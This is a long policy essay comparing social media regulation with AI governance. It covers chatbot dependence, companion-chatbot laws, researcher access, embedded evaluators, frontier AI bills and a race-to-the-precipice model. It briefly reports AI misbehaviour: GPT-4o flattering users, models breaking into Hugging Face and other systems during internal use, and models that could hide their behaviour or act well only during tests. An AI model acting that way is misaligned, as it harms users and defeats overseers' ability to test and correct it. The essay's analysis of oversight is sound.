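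Researchers also disagree about how to measure dependence. In one survey covered by *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, 76 per cent of 1,000 chatbot users counted as lightly or moderately dependent. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged only 1.45 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5 after a week. As with screen time, an alarming percentage may depend heavily on the cutoff the questionnaire uses.

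### A faster response

Meta introduced teen accounts on Instagram in 2024, 12 years after buying it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, about four years after ChatGPT. Huamani and Ortutay suggest that public anger about social media may have encouraged AI companies to act sooner. Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots probably contributed too, since OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. Although OpenAI took fewer years than Meta, ChatGPT already had more than a billion weekly users when the teen version arrived.

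The teen version blocks romantic and sexual conversations and bars the chatbot from suggesting that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. OpenAI estimates users' ages instead of verifying them, using clues such as the kinds of questions they ask. It automatically moves anyone who seems to be under 18 to this version. Ortutay reports that parents can set quiet hours and receive warnings about possible self-harm only if they and the teenager both agree to link their accounts.

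### Remedies for a conversation without an audience

Several of the limits in the Meta settlement apply to features that chatbots do not have. Hiding like counts can reduce the pressure on teenagers to compete with each other, but private conversations with a chatbot have no like counts. The option of a feed without personalised recommendations does not apply either, because a chatbot has no feed of other people's posts. The nearest equivalent to that option is switching off the chatbot's memory, which might make teenagers less attached to it but would also make it a worse tutor.

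Time limits on chatbots restrict the wrong thing. A two-hour daily cap would not have affected any participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial, although heavier users did worse. It would affect heavy users of companion apps, but it could also interrupt homework or cut off someone in a crisis. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) warns that interrupting a relationship with an AI companion may itself affect people's wellbeing, and that the effects may depend on how the company does it. A gradual withdrawal may be safer. In late 2025 Character.AI limited how long users under 18 could spend in open-ended chats, then ended those chats for them altogether.

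Other remedies carry over more easily. A company can turn off a companion app's notifications at night, just as it can on Instagram. Preventing a chatbot from claiming to love a child is like hiding like counts in that both remove a cue that draws the user back.

Chatbots are also easier to quit because they have no audience. Haidt's worry about girls who quit Instagram alone does not apply to them, so an experiment that has individuals stop using a chatbot should capture more of its effect than the equivalent Facebook experiment. Researchers could therefore learn about chatbots faster. The OpenAI and MIT trial appeared in March 2025, a little over two years after ChatGPT launched, while the first large Facebook deactivation experiment appeared 16 years after Facebook launched.

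Harm from chatbots is harder for outsiders to notice because the conversations are private. On social media, a friend may see a worrying post or report a cruel one, but nobody outside the company sees what a chatbot tells a teenager. The company has the whole conversation, so it can detect danger that a social media platform might miss. Parents and regulators depend on the company to look for that danger and act on what it finds.

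### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, was one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. It applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, and excludes customer service tools and most characters in video games. An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled
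- have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring people at risk to crisis services
- remind users it knows are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for those minors or urging them into sexual conduct
- report its crisis referrals to the state every year from July 2027

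People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has a similar law, which requires a reminder every three hours for all users and which its attorney general enforces.

The annual reports may prove more useful than the reminders, because they will produce evidence that outsiders now lack. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never see a three-hour reminder. SB 243 also does little to regulate how companies tune their chatbots. An early version would have banned rewards designed to keep users engaged, but legislators removed the ban. Another California bill, AB 1064, addressed what went wrong with GPT-4o much more directly. It would have kept companion chatbots away from children if the chatbots could foreseeably put a child's approval ahead of the truth or engagement ahead of safety. Governor Newsom, who signed SB 243, vetoed AB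 1064, saying that it might amount to a ban on minors using such tools.

Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, thinks that age restrictions and notice-and-takedown can carry over from platforms to AI companions, but that the available technology limits enforcement. Under notice-and-takedown, a company removes harmful content after someone reports it. This fits the characters that Character.AI's users create and share, but it does little about a private conversation, where the only person who could report the harm may be the one who has grown attached to the chatbot.

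Wu expects lawsuits and antitrust action to help curb addictive design and is less sure about legislation. The Meta cases support Wu's view of lawsuits. Competition is a less reliable remedy, because companies may compete for attention. Meta copied TikTok's short-video format when it started losing users' time to TikTok, and the companion market already has hundreds of apps. Wu also identifies two problems that platform rules cannot address: the social power companies gain by providing companionship, and the effects on society when many people rely on it.

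### Why success would reveal little about catastrophic risk

If these measures work and far fewer teenagers become dependent on chatbots by 2030, governments will have shown that they can improve a consumer product before a whole generation has grown up with it. But they will have learnt almost nothing about whether they can stop a model from helping someone make a pathogen.

Dependence on chatbots is a harm spread across many users, and making a product slightly better for most of them does not stop one determined attacker. Removing the commercial motive to capture attention would not help either. The models that broke into Hugging Face had no consumer audience, and a model sold only to businesses, without adverts, could find flaws in a power grid equally well.

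In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI rewarded something that was easy to measure, its tests missed the resulting behaviour, and the company released the model. A developer could make the same mistake with a system capable of far more harm. OpenAI could correct the flattery within days because users noticed the change and the model was on the company's own servers. Users would not notice the problem if a model hid its behaviour, and a developer could not correct every copy of a model whose weights were already public.

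California already treats the two problems separately. In 2025 it passed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots of any size, and SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A small companion app can violate SB 243 even if its model is far below the SB 53 threshold, and complying with SB 243 would not prevent a frontier developer from training a model that nobody can control.

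## Who gets to look inside the companies

The company that creates a risk usually has the best evidence about it and decides who else may see that evidence. This helps explain why the harms of social media took so long to establish. Platforms record what every user sees and does, while outsiders see only public posts and whatever volunteers share. *To Move Forward with AI* (Carlton and Neikrie, 2023) draws three principles for AI from the campaign to reform social media, one of which is to correct this imbalance. The imbalance may be worse in frontier AI, because outsiders may not know that an unreleased model exists.

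### Access that platforms could withdraw

Belli recalls that social media companies began letting outside researchers use some of their internal data in about 2017. Twitter also published unflattering findings about itself. In 2021, Belli and several colleagues reported that its ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of the seven countries they studied. Elon Musk bought Twitter the following year and dismissed most of Belli's former team within days.

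In August 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers at New York University who were studying political adverts. Thousands of volunteers had installed the researchers' browser extension, which copied the adverts each volunteer saw and Facebook's explanation of why it had shown them. Facebook said the extension collected data without permission and that a privacy agreement with the FTC obliged it to act. An FTC official replied that the agreement allowed for good-faith research.

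In 2023 Twitter ended free access to the software interface that academics had used to collect posts in bulk, and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Meta opened its replacement to academics and non-profit researchers but not to most news organisations.

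Privacy was a reason for some caution, since Cambridge Analytica had obtained its Facebook data through an academic's quiz app. But privacy does not explain the closure of a tool that covered only public posts.

When companies refuse access, outsiders depend on leaks. Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in 2021 and gave them to the *Wall Street Journal*, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The documents included the Instagram research that set off the states' investigation. Facebook complained that the selection was misleading, but outsiders could not check because Facebook kept the rest private.

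Vykhrest (2025) argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that companies should disclose their own failures, because these will come out anyway and a leak destroys trust. This is good advice, but probably too optimistic about how reliably failures come out. Meta's internal deactivation study stayed private for about five years, until a lawsuit exposed it, and we don't know how many other studies have never come out.

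### A right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data that platforms do not publish:

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually Ireland's, because most large platforms have their European headquarters there. The project must study risks to society in the EU, and the researcher must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data.
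2. If the application meets these conditions, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it lacks the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets.
4. The regulator decides, and the researcher must publish the results free of charge.

The platform can object, but it no longer makes the final decision. The detailed procedure took effect only in October 2025, almost three years after the Act entered into force, so it has produced little research yet. A separate part of the article covers public data, and X's failure to provide such data contributed to its €120 million fine. In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have given vetted researchers similar access, but Congress never passed it.

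Article 40 also applies to very large search engines. From January 2027 researchers should therefore be able to request data about ChatGPT's search function, though the article was not written to give them access to an unreleased model.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has also tried to create its own outside check, the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020. Its members are mainly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians. Meta pays for the board through a trust and cannot take the money back. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its advice on general policy.

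The board has ruled against Meta in important cases. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's decision to suspend Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol, but it rejected the indefinite length of the suspension because that had no basis in Facebook's rules. Facebook then limited the suspension to two years.

The same case showed how little the board could find out. Facebook refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including whether the design of its feed had made Trump's posts more visible. Later that year, Haugen's documents revealed the extent of cross-check, a programme that gave millions of prominent users special treatment when they broke the rules. Facebook had told the board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions, and it took the leak for the board to conclude that the company had not been fully forthcoming.

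In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Meta's Oversight Board later criticised the changes as hasty. A similar board for AI could review individual chatbot answers, but it would miss a dangerous ability that no user had yet discovered. To find such abilities, it would need the power to demand evidence about the model itself.

### Safety frameworks

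A typical safety framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The developer tests its models against the thresholds and applies stronger safeguards when a model crosses one. The developer therefore chooses the tests, judges the results and decides how to respond.

A company can also change its safety framework. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also began publishing regular risk reports, which METR has since reviewed.

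Anthropic's argument may be right, since a pause by one company does little if its competitors overtake it. But outsiders gained information about Anthropic's risks while losing a promise about how it would respond to them. Anthropic could withdraw that commitment when its circumstances changed, just as Twitter could withdraw researchers' access.

### Evaluators with a desk and a pass

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff now had access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

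OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR and three other organisations that study or test AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements give evaluators much more access than the platforms gave most academics. They can ask staff why a test failed and examine models before the public uses them. But the comparison with banks is only partly accurate, because bank examiners work for a government that can order the bank to change its practices, and they normally keep their findings secret. METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner could, but it cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

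The right to redact matters because redactions may skew the evidence the public sees. In METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, examples missing from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR disclosed the redactions in its November assessment of Anthropic's research speed, so readers at least knew about them. A company has less room to mislead by omission when the evaluator can say how much is missing and whether it supports the published conclusion.

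### The OpenAI dismissals

Close contact with evaluators also creates disputes about what staff may tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

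The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers also said they feared that what OpenAI had told staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs rules about confidential information, even for staff who work with evaluators, and someone can break those rules for a good reason. The public cannot judge whether these three did, because OpenAI holds the messages and the findings of its investigation. Even if the dismissals were fair, other employees may now tell evaluators less.

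The law may not protect such conversations. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing staff who work on the most serious risks when they report certain dangers or violations of the act. This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so a researcher who tells METR more than the employer permits may have to rely on other laws or on the evaluator's contract.

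### Who tests, who sees and who can intervene

California's law and New York's RAISE Act depend mainly on disclosure, while the EU and the two leading bills in the House of Representatives would let a government intervene before or after a model's release.

| Law or bill | Who tests | Who sees the results | Who can order a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The developer | The public, with redactions; a state emergency office gets incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | No agency can block a release; the attorney general can seek penalties in court |
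| RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | The developer | The public, with redactions; a new office in the state's financial regulator gets incident reports | No agency can block a release; the attorney general can seek penalties in court |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The developer, often with outside evaluators; the European Commission can run its own tests | The Commission, with summaries for the public where needed | The Commission can require changes, or restrict or withdraw a model |
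| Revised FRONTIER Act, proposed | Private organisations licensed by the government | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, with public reports from developers | The government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act, proposed | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government, with greater public disclosure by developers | The commerce secretary could block a release |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They can still weaken the framework if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have removed its promise to pause even if SB 53 had required it to publish that promise. SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. Under the RAISE Act, the usual deadline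 is 72 hours. Neither law's deadlines start until the developer knows about the incident, so neither law would have revealed Anthropic's break-ins before the company searched its records. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law based on frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's code of practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to send the Commission a report on each of these models before release. They also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified people. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the Act still applies to Meta.

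The first version of the FRONTIER Act appeared in Congress in July 2026. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a system in which the government licenses private verifiers to examine very large developers. The verifiers decide whether a developer's framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the developer followed it. Developers would publish risk assessments, with redactions for trade secrets and security, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours this approach because verifiers can adapt to new technology without waiting for Congress to rewrite technical standards. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers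 no way to report violations.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards and that the SAFE AI Act is stronger. The act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used even internally, which would cover the stage at which the 2026 break-ins happened. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities.

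The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, draft text on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures only after 18 months. At METR's recent doubling time of 4.3 months, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about 18-fold over those 18 months.

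Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further in one respect, by requiring approval before any release of an advanced model. In September, Schiff compared AI directly with social media, writing that Congress had failed on the latter and calling for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). But committee approval alone achieves little. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved that summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

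AI companies are also trying to shape these rules. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

### Data about users and access to models

Platform researchers mainly need data about people. To learn whether a feed makes teenagers anxious, they need to know what many teenagers saw and how they felt later. An evaluator testing whether an AI model can help make a pathogen needs access to the model, preferably a version without its usual refusals, but doesn't need user data. To judge whether the model behaves well only during tests, the evaluator may also need its written reasoning, its training history and records of its use inside the company.

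Researchers studying chatbots' effects need both kinds of access. Belli points out that outsiders can study a platform's ranking by collecting what it shows on public profiles, but can't collect private chats this way. Researchers can ask users to donate their conversations, but rare harms are easy to miss. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including an example, and researchers would need about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. The company already has billions of conversations, so a legal right to search a protected sample of them would be much more useful than donations from a few hundred volunteers.

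The risks of publication also differ. A platform dataset can expose people's private lives even after researchers remove their names. An AI evaluation may contain a working method for getting past safeguards, or details of a laboratory step that a model explained correctly, so publishing it in full could help an attacker. Anthropic's redactions concerned another risk, that a report on faster research methods could speed up its competitors.

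None of these dangers requires secrecy from everyone. Vykhrest recommends "measured transparency", which informs the public without revealing a model's vulnerabilities. Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw privately, give it time to fix it, and then publish. For an AI model, a regulator could receive the full report while the public gets the conclusions and a description of what was withheld. If the developer and the evaluator disagree about a redaction, the regulator could decide, much as regulators do under Article 40.

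### Belli's case for outside audits

Belli argues that chatbot companies now ask for the same trust that social media companies once did. SB 53 and the EU AI Act rely mainly on self-assessment, in which the developer chooses the method and defines the harmful behaviour. Belli prefers the model of European food law. A food business is responsible for safety and must document its procedures, but the law defines what "safe" means and public inspectors take their own samples.

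The comparison supports a right to inspect AI companies better than it supports a standard their models must pass. An inspector can count the bacteria in a piece of chicken and compare the result with a legal limit, but nobody has an equivalent measure of how likely a model is to escape control. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* objected that a proposal for federal rules relied on evaluation and audit methods that did not yet exist. Auditors can still check whether a company ran the tests it described, reported the failures and followed its own framework. Those checks would also help researchers develop better methods, but they wouldn't establish that a model was safe.

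The cost of outside evaluation is a weaker objection for frontier developers than for small companies. A hundred outside evaluators at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Skilled evaluators are harder to find than the money, and testing takes time, during which a competitor may release its own model. Exempting small developers would avoid most of the expense, but the exemption would need to exclude any small company with a dangerous model.

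Trade secrets are a stronger reason to limit access, since each additional person could leak a training method or help a thief steal the weights. But evaluators can work on the company's own computers under the same security rules as its staff, so this risk is more a reason to control how they work than to exclude them.

Independence is harder to secure, because an evaluator that depends on a company for access or income has a reason not to offend it. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.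 Pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from a frontier model, so random rechecks would catch fewer bad AI audits. But the experiment is good evidence that auditors' honesty depends partly on who selects and pays them.

Under the White House's voluntary arrangement, the companies choose who gets to look inside them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, with no deadline for the auditors to finish. In September, ARI (2026), the campaign group that criticised the FRONTIER Act, and other organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to reveal, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

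The July FRONTIER Act tried to address the problem by having Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the AI industry, as *Congress moves at tech pace* notes. A regulator could go further by assigning the auditors and paying them from a levy on developers. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would not depend on a company for their next contract, but the government would have to recruit them from a small group of experts that the companies also want to hire.

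## Rivalry with China and national security

Race framing means presenting AI development as a contest between nations that a country could lose by regulating its own developers. A rule that makes a developer test a model for three months before release costs the company three months of sales. Legislators have imposed such costs on drug companies for decades. But if they believe the delay would let China overtake the United States, they will also expect the rule to reduce national power, a loss that even its supporters would share.

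The argument that regulating American developers helps China can persuade people who agree that AI is dangerous, since they may fear a Chinese model more than an American one. It holds only if the rule slows American developers, Chinese developers gain from that, and their gain does more harm than the rule prevents. Some rules don't slow American developers. Publishing a safety framework takes staff time but doesn't delay training, and a developer waiting for outside tests can still use the model for research unless the law also covers internal use.

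### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, set out a simple model of how competition affects caution:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
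3. With probability s, the winner's AI works as intended. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
4. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

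s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with μ set to 2. At that value, differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
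| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they are more hostile, when skill matters less and, surprisingly, when they know more about their capabilities. If μ, the importance of skill, is 1, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about their capabilities have a 50 per cent chance of disaster, compared with none when μ is high enough. But extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then likely to be a skilled team that doesn't need to take risks.

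A politician who describes a Chinese victory as a catastrophe is in effect claiming that e is close to 1. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. A lead of 0.5 allows complete safety if e is 0.5, but only half that level if e is 1. A larger lead therefore leaves more room for caution, which explains why some people support both export controls and safety rules at home.

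The percentages come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race in which only the winner matters and every precaution slows a team down. In reality, some precautions, such as protecting model weights from thieves, help preserve a lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster would hurt every competitor equally. It also leaves out governments, so nobody in it can make all the teams slow down together.

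### From the AI Action Plan to the midterms

The White House titled its July 2025 plan *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan told federal agencies to look for rules that held AI back, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it certain funds. It also called for stronger export controls and for government tests of frontier models for security risks, so it did not treat all controls as obstacles to winning.

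Three weeks earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he argued that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress generally has to act for federal law to displace state law (preemption). California's SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order.

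Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a compromise that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in June 2026. For three years, federal law would displace state laws on developing models but not state laws on using them. Federal duties, which state attorneys general could still enforce, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake", arguing that state legislators had held technology companies to account for two decades while Congress stalled.

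The history of social media supports Carson on this point. States obtained the Meta settlement. Section 230 has preempted inconsistent state laws for thirty years, and Congress has still not replaced them with comparable federal duties. The 2026 draft was better because it included federal duties and an end date, but it would still have stopped states from adding rules at the stage where the most serious AI risks arise.

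By September, the Republican leadership was using the race with China as an argument against federal rules too. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves and that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax". The moratorium Johnson opposed was more drastic than most of the bills then before Congress, which proposed safety frameworks, testing or a means of shutting models down.

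The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *What the Democratic 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, expects this to upset Republican plans for preemption. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts a tougher frontier AI law in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing, approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Hashim used a provisional count of 56 Democratic senators, which means supporters would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster.

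Trump can still veto a bill, Revell notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so the Democrats, with 56 senators and 261 representatives, would need the votes of 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, partly because AI companies are softening their opposition. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute expects the veto threat to favour lighter rules, and argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that Congress should write them.

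### When security arguments favour control

In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5-Cyber could find and exploit software flaws quickly and cheaply. Londono wrote in the Washington Examiner that some members of the Trump administration feared repeated attacks on basic infrastructure and wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", which would mean government approval before sale. Londono considered their reaction a panic that would return with every stronger model.

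The administration chose a milder approach in early June, when Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. But that same month the Commerce Department temporarily suspended Anthropic's newest models, so the federal government was itself keeping models from customers six months after the order against state AI laws.

Both positions follow from a concern for national power. A model that finds flaws in Chinese networks can also find them in American ones, and stealing its weights would erase the lead that light regulation was supposed to protect. A government that wants to stay ahead therefore has reasons to require testing and better security.

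Security agencies tend to work in secret, though. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to oversee AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it". Officials whose job is to prevent attacks may also have little interest in a chatbot that makes teenagers dependent on it, because no foreign rival is involved.

### Facebook's China argument

Social media companies also invoked competition with China, mainly to oppose proposals to break them up. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". He told the senators that American companies needed room to develop features such as face recognition or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. In a 2019 speech at Georgetown University, he said that six of the ten largest internet platforms were Chinese, compared with almost none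 a decade earlier. In 2020 he told a House antitrust hearing that China was exporting its own vision of the internet.

People also framed social media as a race with China, but the argument had less force than it does for AI. The argument did not stop the FTC from suing Facebook in 2020, while Trump was president. Congress had many other reasons for passing so little, including disagreements over privacy and free speech.

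Rivalry with China was a weaker argument against regulating social media than it is for frontier AI, mainly because a feed gave a country little military advantage. If Congress had made Instagram turn off notifications at night, the American armed forces would have lost nothing. Platforms did matter to security in other ways, since Russia used Facebook to reach American voters in 2016, but that was a reason to regulate them. Delaying an AI model that finds software flaws, however, could weaken a country's cyber defences.

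TikTok's history also counts against the claim that regulation lets China take over the market. TikTok overtook American apps when they faced almost no federal regulation, even though its owner, ByteDance, was under stricter rules in China. From September 2021, Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, limited children under 14 to 40 minutes a day while TikTok was growing quickly abroad.

### The politics of the TikTok law

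Congress acted quickly when the platform itself was Chinese-owned. Supporters of the 2024 TikTok law feared that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' data or secretly change what they saw. The House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65, leaders attached it to a foreign aid package, and it became law 50 days after its introduction. In July 2024, the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

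The TikTok law concerned who owned the platform, so an American buyer could have kept its endless scrolling, notifications and appeal to teenagers. Instagram had similar features but was outside the law because its owner was American. Trump set aside even the security argument when it became inconvenient. He had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but in March 2024 he opposed a ban because it would help Facebook.

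AI policy could follow the same pattern. In December 2026, the annual defence bill included new restrictions on chip sales to China, while the main frontier safety bills had not yet come to a vote. The restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they do nothing about dangerous models trained by American companies.

### Is there a race?

There is good evidence that China and the United States are competing in AI. China's government set a goal in 2017 of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's V3 showed that a Chinese developer could come close to the American leaders. Models that find software flaws are useful to armed forces and spies. If AI also speeds up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, a lead of a few months could grow, and the country behind might not catch up.

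The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that American politicians and executives are wrong to describe this competition as a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He found little evidence that China's government was rushing to build it. Chinese policies put more emphasis on using AI throughout the economy. He warned that belief in a race could be self-fulfilling, since each country would treat the other's preparations as proof.

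Something similar happened with nuclear missiles around 1960, when many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but the American build-up continued, and the Soviet Union later responded with its own.

China also regulates its own developers. Since August 2023 it has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Much of this regulation concerns political content, so it is little guide to how China would handle catastrophic risks. But Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier under a form of approval that American opponents of regulation say would make the United States lose the AI race.

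Even if the race is real, a country may do better by holding back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people, as a prisoner's dilemma. In that dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

A small example shows when this holds. Suppose winning alone is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth 0, racing when the rival also races is worth 5 on average, and sharing the technology after both hold back is worth 6. The chance of a disaster that hurts both is 10 per cent if one country races and 20 per cent if both do. The table shows one country's expected payoff.

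| Cost of a disaster | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 7 | −2 | 0 |
| 35 | 6 | 5.5 | −3.5 | −3 |
| 60 | 6 | 3 | −6 | −8 |

If a disaster causes a loss of 20, racing is better whatever the rival does. At 35, racing is better only if the rival races, so two countries that trusted each other would both hold back. At 60, holding back is always better.

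*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that if the winner gains enough, countries will race however large the catastrophe could be. This can happen if a country's own restraint does not make anyone safer. Suppose the chance of disaster in the example is 20 per cent as soon as either country races. A country with a racing rival then faces the same risk whether or not it races, and always gains 4 by racing.

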